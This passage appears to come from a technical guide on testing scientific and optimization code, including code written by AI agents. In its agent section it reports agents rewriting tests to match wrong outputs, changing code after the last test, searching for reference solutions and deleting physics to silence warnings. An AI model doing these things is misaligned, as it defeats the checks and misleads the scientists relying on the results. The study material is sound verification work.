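new[i] = u[i] + r*(u[i-1] - 2*u[i] + u[i+1])
```

`u` holds the old temperatures, and `r` is the diffusivity times the time step, divided by the square of the grid spacing. The table shows how three relations perform on four mutants, with uneven starting temperatures and an `r` of 0.2.

| Mutant | Adding 10 degrees | Reversing the rod | Doubling all temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| `3*u[i]` instead of `2*u[i]` | Detected | Missed | Missed |
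| `u[i]` instead of `u[i+1]` | Missed | Detected | Missed |
| An extra 0.01 degrees at every step | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| `2*r` instead of `r` | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Together the relations detect three of the four mutants, or 75%. If the tester added nine more mutants that multiplied `r` by other factors, the same relations would detect 3 of 13, or 23%. A detection rate therefore depends on which mutants the tester chooses as well as on the relations.

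It also matters whether mutants resemble real faults. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) cites evidence that tests which detect more mutants tend to detect more real faults, but notes that the link has limits.

Running many mutants takes time. *Metamorphic Coverage* (Ba, Jiang and Rigger, 2025) proposes a faster measure, which counts the code that one run of a metamorphic test executes but another does not. It would work poorly for the rod, because both runs execute the same lines under all three relations in the table, so each relation would score zero.

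### Why detection rates differ so much

In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (2014), Liu, Kuo and colleagues found that relations could almost replace an oracle. They tested the relations on five Java programs, each with 212 to 1,905 mutants. The programs found the nearest neighbours of a point, simplified an abstract machine, packed several knapsacks, multiplied sparse matrices, and chose sets that together cover a list of items. Computer science students with three hours of training wrote the relations, and the team discarded the invalid ones, leaving 16 to 27 per program.

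The team compared the relations with two other ways of testing. One ran 1,000 random inputs and used the original program as an oracle. The other ran the same inputs but noticed only crashes. The score was the share of the gap between them that the relations closed:

(detected by relations − detected by crashes)/(detected by oracle − detected by crashes).

If crashes reveal 30 mutants, the oracle 80 and the relations 75, the score is (75 − 30)/(80 − 30), or 0.9. The actual scores ranged from 0.96 to 1.18. Scores can exceed 1 because the follow-up inputs sometimes triggered faults that the random inputs did not.

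On average, three to six relations were enough to score 0.9. Of the 99 relations, 19 scored at least 0.9 alone and 14 scored below 0.1. Sets of dissimilar relations did better than sets chosen at random. The relations also revealed three real faults in the original programs. In the matrix program, the code set element 0 of an array instead of element 1.

Saha and Kanewala (2019), in *Fault Detection Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations Developed for Testing Supervised Classifiers*, found a much lower detection rate. They tested a program from Weka, a machine-learning library, that assigns a data point to the most common category among its nearest neighbours. One of their eleven relations was that reordering the measurements should not change the category. The relations detected only 105 of 709 mutants (14.8%). Xie and colleagues had earlier detected 19 of 24 mutants (79%) with the same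 relations.

Saha and Kanewala think the earlier study used too narrow a selection of mutants. But their overall detection rate of 14.8% is hard to reconcile with their other figures. They report detecting 43.6% of a random sample of 100 mutants from one tool and 35.1% of 100 from another, which would leave only about 26 detections among the other 509 mutants. That is far fewer than chance would explain, so the 14.8% is best treated as a rough figure.

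The two studies also measured detection differently. A mutant that no input exposes lowers Saha and Kanewala's rate but doesn't affect Liu and colleagues' score, which includes only mutants that an oracle could detect. The programs' outputs differed too. A classifier returns a single category, which a small error in the distances often leaves unchanged, whereas the program in the 2014 study that returned the neighbours themselves scored 0.96.

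Another reason relations miss faults is that each works best on the kind of fault it matches. In *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three language models write 292 mutants of 12 small scientific programs, with faults such as a broken conservation law or an unsuitable numerical setting. On average, relations detected 27.5% of the mutants when they matched the kind of fault and 6.1% when they did not. The size of this difference is uncertain because the study covered only 12 programs, and it was smaller than the team's target. One fault cut a neural network's training from at most 1,000 rounds to 5, but the relation allowed so much variation that the result still passed.

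Only 15 of these mutants matched any of the 1,250 that a standard tool produced. Standard tools mostly make small edits, such as replacing a plus with a minus, while Song and colleagues found AI-generated simulations that lacked whole terms of the equation. A high detection rate on standard mutants is therefore weak evidence that the same relations will detect the faults that language models introduce.

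### Tests for generated optimization models

Planted faults show how often relations miss faults, but not always why. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, proved which faults their tests can and cannot detect, then checked these predictions on mutants. They tested optimization models, which find the cheapest or most profitable plan within given limits. A language model writes the optimization model from a plain-language description. The tester then changes a number from the description, solves the model again and compares the two optimal values.

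Suppose a shop needs 100 crates. Supplier A charges $4 per crate and can deliver up to 80. Supplier B charges $6 and can deliver up to 120. If the shop buys a crates from A and b from B, the problem is to minimize

4a + 6b

subject to a + b ≥ 100, a ≤ 80 and b ≤ 120, with neither amount negative. This is a linear program, because the cost and the limits contain only multiples of a and b. The best plan is to buy 80 crates from A and 20 from B, for $440.

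| Test | Change | Result from a correct model | Example of a fault it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Double A's limit to 160 | The cost does not rise (it falls to $400) | With a ≥ 80 instead of a ≤ 80, it rises from $400 to $640 |
| Curvature | Require 60, then 140 crates | The average of the two costs ($460) is at least the original cost | The model uses the 100 as a price |
| Crush | Set B's limit to 0 | No plan is possible | Without B's limit, the model still returns $440 |
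| Prohibitive price | Raise A's price to $1 million | The cost is the same as without A ($600) | Without A's price, the model returns $120 |
| Zero requirement | Require 0 crates | The cost is zero | A model that maximizes the cost returns $1,040 |
| Exchange | Swap A's price and limit with B's | The cost stays at $440 | If the model multiplies B's price by 10, the cost changes from $1,520 to $600 |

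Most of the tests have preconditions. The crush test doesn't work on A's limit, because B can supply all 100 crates alone, and the prohibitive-price test doesn't work on B, because A can't supply them all. Li and Hai therefore certify each precondition before running a test, usually by having the solver check it. To check the crush test's precondition, the solver needs a trusted formulation of the problem.

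Some tests check properties that hold for every linear program, such as that doubling all the prices doubles the cost. These tests can reveal a broken connection to the solver but not a wrong formulation, because a wrong linear program also has these properties.

### What soundness depends on

Li and Hai prove that a correct model always passes their tests if each number in the description is correctly labelled as a limit, a requirement, a price or another type of quantity. If A's limit of 80 is mislabelled as a requirement, the test passes only if the cost rises when the number does. The correct model's cost falls, so the test reports a violation. A violation therefore proves only that the model is inconsistent with the labels.

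The labels were accurate in the main experiment, which used 326 correct models from NL4OPT, a collection of word problems with expert formulations. The tests flagged none of these models, while a method with a fixed threshold flagged 54.9% of them.

Li and Hai then made 6,947 mutants. The table gives the share detected for eight of the eleven kinds of error. The last column gives the results when the tests had no trusted formulation and had to check preconditions on the faulty model itself.

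| Planted error | With a trusted formulation | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizing instead of minimizing, or the reverse | 100% | 100% |
| A limit in the wrong direction | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| A missing cost or profit term | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| A missing constraint | 42.9% | 0% |
| The limits of two constraints swapped | 41.4% | 16.5% |
| One quantity multiplied by 10 | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| The whole objective doubled | 0% | 0% |
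| An extra constraint that has no effect | 0% | 0% |

The first five rows are the core errors, and the tests detected 56.1% of them. Li and Hai also report a detection rate of 70.0% for a different group, 1,515 mutants whose preconditions they had certified. This group includes some kinds of error that are not in the core group. For mutants with the same kinds of error but no certified precondition, the rate was 23.5%.

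The zero for missing constraints in the last column matters most for new code, where the generated model may be the only formulation available. Any constraint the model omits is then left out of the list of things to test.

Some faults leave the optimal value unchanged, so comparing it with the correct value does not reveal them. In the crate problem, for example, a model without B's limit still returns $440. The tests detected 40.4% of the 1,321 mutants of this kind, so relations are more useful for these faults than a reference output for the original problem.

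The results were much worse when a language model did the labelling. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, labelled the numbers in NL4OPT problems and wrote the optimization models. The tests flagged 27.6% of the optimization models with a wrong optimal value, but also 27.6% of those with the right one (155 of 562). A violation was therefore almost no evidence that the value was wrong. Li and Hai examined the 155 models and found that 119 were correct and had failed because of wrong labels. The other 36 had real faults, but the test had reported the actual fault in only 5 of them.

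A simple precaution was to ignore tests that relied on a number's label when that label conflicted with how the model used the number. This cut the flags on models with the right value from 155 to 13, but the tests then detected only 15.9% of the models with a wrong value.

A language model asked to judge the formulations detected more faults than Li and Hai's tests but raised false alarms. On a panel of 132 mutants and 60 correct models, a majority vote of five answers from DeepSeek-V4-flash detected 93.2% of the mutants and wrongly rejected 11.7% of the correct models. The tests detected 47.7% of the mutants and rejected none of the correct models. Li and Hai suggest acting first on the violations the tests find and treating the language model's rejections as advice.

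### Three faults that leave no trace

The tests missed two of the planted errors, as Li and Hai had predicted, and few tests other than exchange tests could detect a third. The crate problem shows why these errors are hard to detect.

**A factor on the whole objective.** If the model doubles both prices, the cost is $880 instead of $440. Costs double in every test, so all the comparisons come out the same, and a cost of zero stays zero. The best plan is still 80 crates from A and 20 from B. Li and Hai regard this fault as harmless because it never changes the decision, but a shop that used the model to set its budget would set aside twice as much as it needed.

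**A constraint that never matters in the tests.** Suppose the model contains an extra limit, a ≤ 150. The shop never buys more than 100 crates from A in the table's tests, so the limit has no effect. If the shop needs 200 crates and A can supply all of them, the correct cost is $800, but the faulty model buys 150 from A and 50 from B, for $900. A test that raised the requirement and A's supply limit together would reveal the fault.

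**A wrong factor on one quantity.** Suppose the model multiplies B's price by 10. Raising B's price still never lowers the cost, and a prohibitive price for A still gives the same cost as a model without A. Every test on a single quantity passes because the model behaves like a correct one in which B charges $60. The exchange test detects the error by giving B's price to A, whose price the model doesn't multiply. This test needs two quantities that play the same role but have different values, so it detected only 38.8% of such errors. If both suppliers charged $6 and had the same limit, swapping them would change nothing and the test would miss the error.

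### Why a threshold cannot solve the problem

The threshold method comes from an earlier system called ReLoop. It shrinks a limit to a thousandth of its value and flags the model if the optimal value changes by less than 5%. The idea is that if the optimal value barely changes, the model has probably left the limit out.

But the cost may not change in a correct model either. Suppose the shop's warehouse holds 200,000 crates. A thousandth of that is 200, which still leaves room for 100 crates, so the cost stays at exactly $440 and the method flags a correct model. Lowering the threshold to 1% or 0.01% does not help, because the change is zero. With a threshold of zero, the method never flags anything, because no change is smaller than zero. Shrinking the limit further does not prevent the false alarm, because a large enough warehouse would still cause it. Li and Hai conclude that no tester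 of this kind can be both sound and useful.

Their crush test avoids the problem because it also uses the trusted formulation, which shows that no plan is possible when the warehouse's capacity is set to zero. A correct model must report this, while a model without the capacity limit still returns $440.

The proof applies to simulation tests that only require an output to change noticeably, but not to tolerances in general, which allow for error around a predicted value. The one-degree requirement in the rod test is sound only because the tester first calculated that a correct simulation would show a 4.7-degree increase at that time.

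### What carries over to simulations

The reasoning behind the three blind spots also applies outside linear programming. If a simulation uses twice the conductivity it should, a test that varies only the conductivity compares correct solutions for the wrong materials. Outputs that should rise with conductivity still do, and the limits at zero and infinite conductivity stay the same, so checking these properties doesn't reveal the error.

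An exchange test can miss a fault that affects both sides equally. For example, suppose a rod has two equal halves, with conductivities of 1 on the left and 3 on the right, and its left end is held at 100 degrees and its right end at 0. The steady temperature at the join is 25 degrees, and it should stay at 25 when the two materials and the two end temperatures are swapped. If the code doubles only the left conductivity, the join is at 40 degrees before the swap and 14.3 after it, which reveals the fault. If the code doubles both conductivities, the join is at 25 degrees in both runs, so the test passes. The steady temperatures are correct, but the rod reaches them twice as fast as it should.

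An error that scales every value by the same factor is more serious in a simulation than in an optimization problem. Doubling every price does not change which plan is cheapest, but people usually run a simulation to get the number itself, and a predicted temperature rise of 40 degrees is wrong if the correct rise is 20.

Other results depend on linear programming. The direction tests are sound because a looser limit only adds possible plans, so the best one can't get worse. Simulations have no such general guarantee, and two physical effects can compete, as with warm water in a reactor. The curvature test and the exact agreement at a prohibitive price also rely on linear programming. Solvers find the optimum almost exactly, so Li and Hai could use a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁵. Most simulations have truncation error and need looser tolerances, which hide more faults. The detection percentages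 therefore shouldn't be applied to simulations.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

| Fault | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The same factor everywhere | A rod with twice the conductivity | One exactly solvable case |
| A factor on one of several similar quantities | Twice the conductivity in the left half only | An exchange relation |
| A term that is zero in the exact cases | Conductivity that should vary with temperature | A manufactured solution |
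| Code or limits that the tests never reach | The extra limit of 150 crates | A wider range of inputs, with several changed at once |
| An error too small or too specific for the relation | A random number generator with a faulty last digit | A relation of another kind |

The last row comes from a real fault in NumPy that Li and colleagues examined in their study of scientific mutants. The last binary digit of every single-precision random number was zero. The numbers still passed checks on their average, range and distribution shape. Counting how often the last digit was 1 revealed the fault, because it was never 1, when it should have been 1 about half the time.

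**Exactly solvable cases.** The exact solution for a rod that starts with a temperature of sin(πx/L) helps to check proposed relations. Comparing the code's output with it also reveals a doubled conductivity, because the middle of the rod cools too fast. The tester has to choose a case whose result depends on the suspect quantity. The steady temperature of a uniform rod with fixed end temperatures would not reveal this fault, because it doesn't depend on the conductivity.

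An exact case checks more inputs when it is combined with relations. For a pendulum, rescaling tests establish that the period is √(L/g) times some function of the angle. One correct period then gives the value of that function at that angle, so the code should be right at that angle for every length and every strength of gravity. Without the relation, the exact case would check only one length and one strength of gravity.

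**Manufactured solutions.** Exact solutions are scarce. *Code-Verification Techniques for Hypersonic Reacting Flows in Thermochemical Nonequilibrium* (2020) notes that they cover only a small part of the problems its code is meant to solve. *Verification of BOUT++ by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2016), about a plasma simulation program, says that they usually exist only for simple shapes and simplified equations.

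The method of manufactured solutions works backwards. The tester chooses a solution first and then changes the problem to fit it. Suppose the rod's conductivity is 1 + T in suitable units, so that its steady temperature obeys

d/dx[(1 + T) dT/dx] + S = 0

where S is the heat supplied at each point and x runs from 0 to 1. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a solution, such as T = sin πx.
2. Substitute it into the equation and solve for S, which gives S = π² sin πx − π² cos 2πx.
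3. Run the program with this S and with both ends at zero.
4. Compare the output with sin πx on several grids, and check that the error shrinks at the expected rate.

As the grid is refined, the temperature that a correct program computes at the middle of the rod approaches 1. If the code ignores the effect of temperature on conductivity, it solves d²T/dx² + S = 0, and the solution is sin πx + ½ sin² πx. The temperature at the middle is then 1.5, however fine the grid is.

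The chosen solution has to be complicated enough to involve every term, but it doesn't have to be physically realistic, as *A High Order Stabilized Solver for the Volume Averaged Navier-Stokes Equations* (2022) points out. It should also be smooth, with mostly nonzero derivatives. Since sin πx is zero at both ends, a test that uses it would miss a program that always sets the ends to zero. Adding 2 + x to the solution would fix that, though the tester would have to recalculate S.

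Checking the rate of convergence matters as well as checking the answer. *Manufactured Solutions for the Method-of-Moments Implementation of the Electric-Field Integral Equation* (2020) tested manufactured solutions on four errors planted in code for electromagnetic fields. Increasing the weights used to calculate integrals by 1% made those integrals wrong however fine the mesh. With another error, the output still converged to the right answer, but more slowly than it should have, and only the rate revealed the fault.

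The method also works on automatically generated code. *OpenSBLI* (2016) describes software that turns equations into a program for solving them, using fixed rules instead of a language model. The developers tested six versions with orders of accuracy from 2 to 12. The errors shrank as expected, apart from an irregularity at order 12 that rounding error probably caused.

As with relations, the tester should derive S from the equation in the task, not from the code. The program also has to accept an added source, so the tester may have to change the program for the test.

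Manufactured solutions are usually smooth, so they rarely test the parts of a program that handle shock waves. *Eilmer* (2022), which describes a flow solver, supplements them with an exact solution for a flow with a shock and separate tests of small components.

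## Using the tests on code written by AI agents

Most of the evidence so far comes from planted faults and from tests that people carefully chose. An AI agent, a language model that can run its code and revise it, usually writes its own tests and decides whether they are enough. Hamdi and Shor's November 2026 study gives the most detailed account of how this goes wrong in scientific code.

The study uses 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a method that divides a structure into small elements and calculates how each one deforms. Fifteen models first wrote each program in a single attempt without running it, and between 33% and 87% of their programs were correct. Six of the models then worked as agents, attempting every task five times with each of two sets of tools, for a total of 1,020 attempts. Of these, 677 produced correct code and 94 ended without a submission, nearly always because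 the agent had used up its budget. In all of the other 249, the agent tested its code before submitting it, but the code disagreed with the reference outputs.

### Why the agents' own checks failed

Three language models read the record of each failed attempt and sorted its testing mistakes into categories. A fourth model settled the 145 cases in which the three disagreed, so the percentages are approximate. They add up to more than 100% because many attempts contained several mistakes.

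| Mistake | Share of the 249 failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests covered too few situations | 73.1% | The agent tested only a cube aligned with the axes, and the code failed on a distorted mesh |
| The agent relied on general consistency checks | 70.3% | It took a symmetric matrix as evidence that the whole calculation was right |
| The tests shared an error or an unchecked assumption with the code | 28.5% | Both used the same wrong meaning of a material parameter |
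| The agent changed a test to fit the output | 12.0% | It replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that gave the wrong one |
| The agent changed the code after the last test | 6.0% | The new version gave a negative total for permanent strain, which can only grow |
| The tolerance was too loose | 4.4% | It was larger than the expected displacement, so an output of zero would pass |

These are shares of failures, not failure rates. Hamdi and Shor did not examine how agents tested the 677 correct programs. If 70% of those agents also relied on general consistency checks, relying on them would have had no connection with failure.

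The second row matters most here because many metamorphic relations are general consistency checks. In one attempt, the model GLM-5.2 wrote a program that calculates how a three-dimensional elastic body moves under a load. The model checked that the stiffness matrix, which relates forces to displacements, was symmetric, and also checked the response to rigid-body motion and the volume conversion factor for a cube-shaped element. The program passed, and GLM-5.2 treated this as confirmation that the formulation was correct, but the program then gave wrong results on a distorted mesh.

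It is easy for faulty code to pass such checks. Finite element programs usually build the stiffness matrix as

K = ∫ BᵀDB dV

where B converts the displacements of an element's corners into strains and D converts strains into stresses. As long as D is symmetric, K is symmetric too, even if every number in B is wrong. A cube aligned with the axes is also a special case. The matrix that maps a standard element onto the real one has nine entries, and for such a cube six of them are zero. An error in how the code uses those six has no effect until the element is skewed.

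### A translation test that found a fault

A similar check revealed a real fault in another attempt, in which Claude Fable 5.1 wrote code to calculate how a sheet of rubber-like material deforms and GPT-6 Astra tested it. The first version matched an exact solution for uniform deformation to about 10⁻¹¹, but Astra found errors with other loads and meshes. After Fable corrected one mistake in the matrix that the solver uses to improve its guess, the number of failed tests fell from seven to four.

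Astra then moved the whole boundary of the sheet by the same amount. The inside should have moved with it, but the interior node, a point where elements meet, ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative of a shape function. Shape functions interpolate between the nodes of an element, so that the slope of the displacement is

∂u/∂x = Σ uᵢ ∂Nᵢ/∂x

where uᵢ is the displacement of node i and Nᵢ is its shape function. The shape functions add up to 1 everywhere, so their derivatives add up to zero. If every node moves by the same distance c, the slope is c times zero, and the material isn't stretched. With one wrong derivative the sum is no longer zero, and the program calculates a strain that doesn't exist. The third version passed all 27 of Astra's tests and the independent evaluation.

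The violation proved that the code was faulty, but passing the test would have shown much less. For instance, if the code had doubled every derivative, the derivatives would still have added up to zero and the code would have passed. A uniform stretch of 1% would reveal that fault, because the program would report a strain of 2%.

### Separating the coder from the tester

The rubber sheet came from an experiment in which Hamdi and Shor assigned coding and testing to different models. Both models received the task description, but their conversations were separate. The tester could run the program but not read its source code. It kept its tests from one version to the next and sent the coder the names of the failed tests and written comments. Only the tester could decide when to submit.

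| Coder | Tester | Correct out of 85 | Coder's model alone, without running code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | 79 | 70 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | 75 | 74 |

The first pairing had the best results in the study, with an estimated 88.8% chance that three attempts at the same task would all succeed. The estimate was 68.8% for Astra alone and 78.8% for Claude Opus 5, the best single agent.

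It's not clear how much of this improvement came from separating the roles. Neither Astra nor Fable was tested as a single agent that could run and revise its own code, so the last column of the table shows their results without any feedback. The pairs could run code, had a larger budget and had the knowledge of a second model, and any of these could explain the gain. When Fable was the coder, the gain was only one program out of 85. Hamdi and Shor call the experiment exploratory and recommend comparing pairs with single agents that have the same computing budget.

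The testers also approved 16 wrong programs out of 170. Fifteen of these came from two tasks that required the shape functions of the Specht triangle, an element for thin plates. The 15 models working alone had gotten these functions right in only 4 of 75 attempts. In a version of the plate task that supplied code for the shape functions, both pairs succeeded every time. This suggests that a separate tester helps little when both models lack the same knowledge.

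A model's skill at writing code is a poor guide to whether it will be a good tester. In another part of the study, models wrote tests without running them, and a test counted as successful only if it accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones. Fable wrote the best code of all 15 models, but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded, compared with 82.6% of Astra's. The pairing with Fable as the tester still did slightly better, but the difference was only four programs and could be due to chance.

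### Turning written requirements into checks

Tasks usually state their requirements in words and equations, which a tester must turn into code to run as checks. *Rules to Tools* (Ning, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents repair programs better when someone has already done this. The agents started with programs that had failed SciCode tasks. They all used the same DeepSeek model and received a written description of each check, including its inputs and tolerance. Half of them could also call a ready-made version of the check, while the others had to program it themselves to run it.

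One check covers code that rotates spherical harmonics, which are functions that describe patterns on a sphere. Ning and colleagues planted a fault by transposing the rotation matrix, which reverses the rotation. The faulty code still passed three obvious tests, because a rotation by zero changed nothing, a rotation followed by its inverse restored the pattern, and the pattern's size stayed the same. A program that turns arrows clockwise instead of anticlockwise would also pass these tests, even though a quarter turn would leave an east-pointing arrow pointing south instead of north. The team's own check detects the fault by comparing the rotated pattern's values with the correct ones in four directions.

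For seven of the tasks, the team recorded how it arrived at its checks:

1. A DeepSeek model read the public task description, without seeing any candidate program, and proposed 21 checks.
2. The team compared the proposals with the laws and definitions in the task and ran them on programs known to be correct.
3. The team settled on 14 checks, two for each task. People had specified three of these by hand.
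4. The final checks raised no false alarms in 36 trials on correct programs, and they detected all seven faults that the team planted.

The same checks flagged only one of the seven programs that had actually failed. In an earlier group of eight tasks, they flagged two of the eight failed programs, for a total of 3 out of 15. The checks detected all seven planted faults, but each of those faults was designed to break a particular relation. Their detection shows that the checks work as intended, but not that real faults break the same relations.

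Across these 15 tasks, agents with only the written descriptions repaired 26 of 30 programs, and agents with the ready-made checks repaired 29 of 30. The two groups did equally well on eleven tasks, while agents with the checks did better on three and agents with the descriptions did better on one. A split at least as uneven as three to one would happen by chance 62.5% of the time. On two of the three tasks where agents with the checks did better, the checks had found nothing wrong with the starting program. In one of those two, a molecular simulation, the successful agents found and corrected the faults with their own Python code.

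In a separate group of 12 tasks, each set of agents repaired 13 of 24 programs. On five more tasks, agents with the ready-made checks repaired 7 of 10 programs and the other agents repaired 3, but the team had used those tasks while developing the checks. Across the 15 main tasks, the ready-made checks nearly doubled the processor time spent running code. The study is therefore weak evidence that such checks improve repairs, although a score of 26 out of 30 on the main tasks left little room for improvement.

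### Checks before and after a simulation

The system that Yang described in March 2026 applies a fixed set of checks to every simulation. One agent turns the request into a structured specification, another writes and runs the program, and a third, the Judge Agent, can reject their work. Before the program runs, the Judge checks that

- the units are consistent
- the boundary and initial conditions are complete and compatible
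- the problem has a stable solution and the numerical method converges to it
- the type of problem has been identified correctly
- the calculation is affordable.

Afterwards, it checks conservation laws, symmetry, physical limits, whether quantities rise or fall as they should, and how closely the output satisfies the equations.

Silent failures fell from 42% to 1.5% of the 134 test cases, mostly because of the checks before the run. The output checks, which most resemble the tests in this reference, caught only 6 of the 54 failures that the Judge prevented, though they had fewer left to catch because they ran second.

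The two remaining failures occurred near bifurcations, one in a buckling problem and one in a fluid flow that can take several forms. Yang had proposed but not yet built a simple metamorphic test for such cases, which would rerun the simulation with its parameters changed by 5% and flag a large jump in the output.

Besides the deliberately difficult cases, the 134 include 12 that Yang used to design the checks. The other 72 came from 12 outside scientists and are better evidence. The success rate on these rose from 53% to 89%. The Judge rejected five of the 72 requests. Three of the five had no well-defined solution, and two were merely ambiguous.

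Yang, whose company develops the system, is the paper's only author. An outside coordinator collected the 72 tasks before the system ran any of them, and the scientists compared the results with their own. Three other researchers repeated only the 12 development problems. When Yang submitted 20 deliberately unclear requests, the first agent wrote down the wrong equations for four of them. Yang reports in one passage that the Judge caught all four errors, but in another that it caught 75%. The discrepancy matters because the system's error estimates are valid only if the specification is right.

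### Misread tasks

A program can be entirely consistent even if it is based on a misread task. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 build simulations of factories. Of 243 attempts, 207 produced a valid simulation, 6 produced none, and 30 produced one that ran but answered the question wrongly.

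The researchers then wrote eight checks, including one that parts don't vanish and one that no worker is busy at a stopped machine. The checks flagged 16 of the 30 wrong simulations and 21 of the 207 valid ones. Fifteen of those 16 wrong simulations counted an operator as working during a break. The researchers already knew about these failures when they wrote the checks, so the checks would probably detect a smaller share of new failures.

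Most of the errors that the checks missed came from misreading the task. In one task, the agent was given a model of a factory and told that demand had doubled. The model already included the higher demand, but the agent doubled it again in all nine attempts. In another task, the agent read minutes as hours in two attempts, which made the factory's output 60 times too low. Comparing two runs of the simulation doesn't reveal these errors, because both runs contain the same misreading.

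*Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) separates two kinds of checks in a system that simulates underground carbon dioxide storage. Physics checks test, for example, mass balance, which requires the increase in stored carbon dioxide to equal the amount injected. Other checks compare the simulation with the request, including the injection rate and stop time. A simulation that injects at half the requested rate would pass the mass balance check but fail the comparison with the request.

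### Comparing several generated programs

Another way to test code without a reference output is to generate several programs for the same task and see whether they agree. Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing*, applied a metamorphic relation to the language model itself, in which descriptions with the same meaning should lead to programs that do the same thing. They had GPT-4 reword each of 164 short programming problems and write a program for every version. Their method rejects the original program if more than half of the others ever give a different output. With five descriptions per problem, it detected 18 of 24 wrong programs and rejected 12 of 140 correct ones. It missed faults mostly when the rewordings were so similar that all the programs were based on the same misreading of the problem.

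Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, proved what a disagreement implies. Let E be the probability that a generated program gives the wrong output for a typical input, and let I be the probability that two independently generated programs give different outputs. If two outputs differ, at least one of them is wrong, so

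I ≤ 2E.

If two programs written by a model disagree 30% of the time, the model's programs must be wrong at least 15% of the time on average. Agreement doesn't prove that programs are correct, because they can agree on a wrong answer. Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on two sets of short Python problems, with ten programs for each problem. Disagreement revealed about two-thirds of the problems on which a model made errors. On problems where the programs always agreed, the average error rate was still 19% for one set and 5% for the other.

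None of these problems was scientific. The proof assumes that each input has only one correct output, but two correct simulations can differ because they use different grids or numerical methods. The tester would need a tolerance based on the truncation error of both programs. Even a large difference may be harmless if the programs simulate a ruler that can buckle to either side, since both results can be correct.

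Comparing programs can still reveal faults that relations miss. The rod simulation with twice the conductivity, for instance, would give different temperatures from a correct program. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira found a real error through a similar comparison, when an agent's simulations of a welding workshop disagreed with a published model built by experts. The error was in the published model, and once it was corrected, the results agreed to within 1%.

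The factory tasks also show that comparing attempts can fail badly. All nine attempts at the task with doubled demand misread it in the same way. On the task with the operator's break, 15 of 18 attempts were wrong, so a tester who trusted the majority would have chosen the wrong answer. A second model would not have helped, because both models made both mistakes.

### A working procedure

The failures in these studies suggest the following procedure for a scientist who asks an agent for a simulation. No study has yet tested the whole procedure.

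**1. Defining the task.** The scientist should write down the unit of every input and the definition of every output, and resolve any ambiguity. In the factory study, a later version of the operator task defined a worker's busy time as time spent working on a part. Claude Opus 5.5 then got it right in all three attempts, although it was also using different simulation software.

**2. The relations and tolerances should be set before anyone writes the code.** Kimi K3, one of the models in the finite element study, had a correct expected stress in its tests but replaced it when the program gave a different value. A tolerance set in advance is harder to adjust in response to the program's output. It should also be small enough to reject an output of zero, unlike the one GPT-5.6 Luna chose. The test plan should include irregular inputs, such as a distorted mesh, and at least one case with an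 exact solution.

**3. A separate tester should derive the tests from the specification.** In another attempt, Kimi K3 used the same wrong meaning of a material parameter in its program and in its tests. A tester who hasn't seen the code is less likely to repeat such a mistake, but a second model may misread the same sentence in the specification. The scientist should check ambiguous parameters against a textbook or data sheet. For example, steel that has begun to yield needs increasing stress to stretch further. Engineers may describe this by the slope of stress against total strain or permanent strain. If the steel's elastic stiffness is 200 gigapascals and the slope against total strain is 20, the slope against permanent strain is 22.2, so confusing the two gives a plausible but slightly wrong result.

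The coder should also have no access to the tester's files or to any reference solution. In preliminary runs of the finite element study, some agents searched for the reference code.

**4. Trying the tests on programs of known quality helps find bad tests.** A correct program for a simpler problem can expose a false relation, and planted faults can expose a test that never fails. Ning and colleagues needed this step to get from 21 proposals to 14 usable checks. Without it, mistakes like the wrong labels in Li and Hai's study could cause false alarms. Catching planted faults is only a minimum requirement, because Ning and colleagues detected few of the real failures.

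**5. Keeping every failed test.** The tester should rerun all earlier tests on each new version, change a test only because of the theory or a measured numerical error, and record the reason. In the rubber-sheet example, Astra kept all its tests through three versions of the program, so a correction could not bring back an earlier fault unnoticed.

**6. Each repair needs a check that the requested calculation is still there.** While Taverniers and colleagues were developing their system, it rewrote an input file to get rid of some warnings and also removed the event that started the solver. The simulator then finished without taking any time steps. The models in MooseBench deleted parts of the physics in the same way. Comparing the old and new versions line by line is a quick way to notice such deletions.

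**7. Test the exact version that the agent submits.** In 15 of the finite element failures, the agent changed its program after the last test. Fourteen of these occurred with a set of tools that accepted a program if the agent's most recent run had ended without an error, whatever that run contained. A short function can identify the version:

```python
import hashlib, pathlib

def fingerprint(path):
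    return hashlib.sha256(pathlib.Path(path).read_bytes()).hexdigest()
```

A file's fingerprint changes if even one character of the file changes. The tester records the fingerprint with the test results, and the scientist compares it with the fingerprint of the submitted file. If the program consists of several files, each needs its own fingerprint.

**8. Record what nobody tested.** GPT-5.6 Sol tested its program only on a cube aligned with the axes. A note that it had not tried distorted meshes would have warned a user before the program failed on one. For the rod simulation, the record might look like this:

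| Test | Inputs | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 10 degrees everywhere | Uneven starting temperatures | Agreement within 10⁻⁸ degrees | Passed |
| Reversing the rod | Unequal end temperatures | Agreement within 10⁻⁸ degrees | Passed |
| Exact solution for a sine-shaped start | 20, 40 and 80 cells, with the time step divided by four each time | Error falls to about a quarter each time | Passed |
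| Conductivity that varies along the rod | None | None | Not tested |
| Heat loss to the air | None | None | Not tested |

Someone who later wants to simulate a rod made of two metals can see from this record that the program needs another test first.
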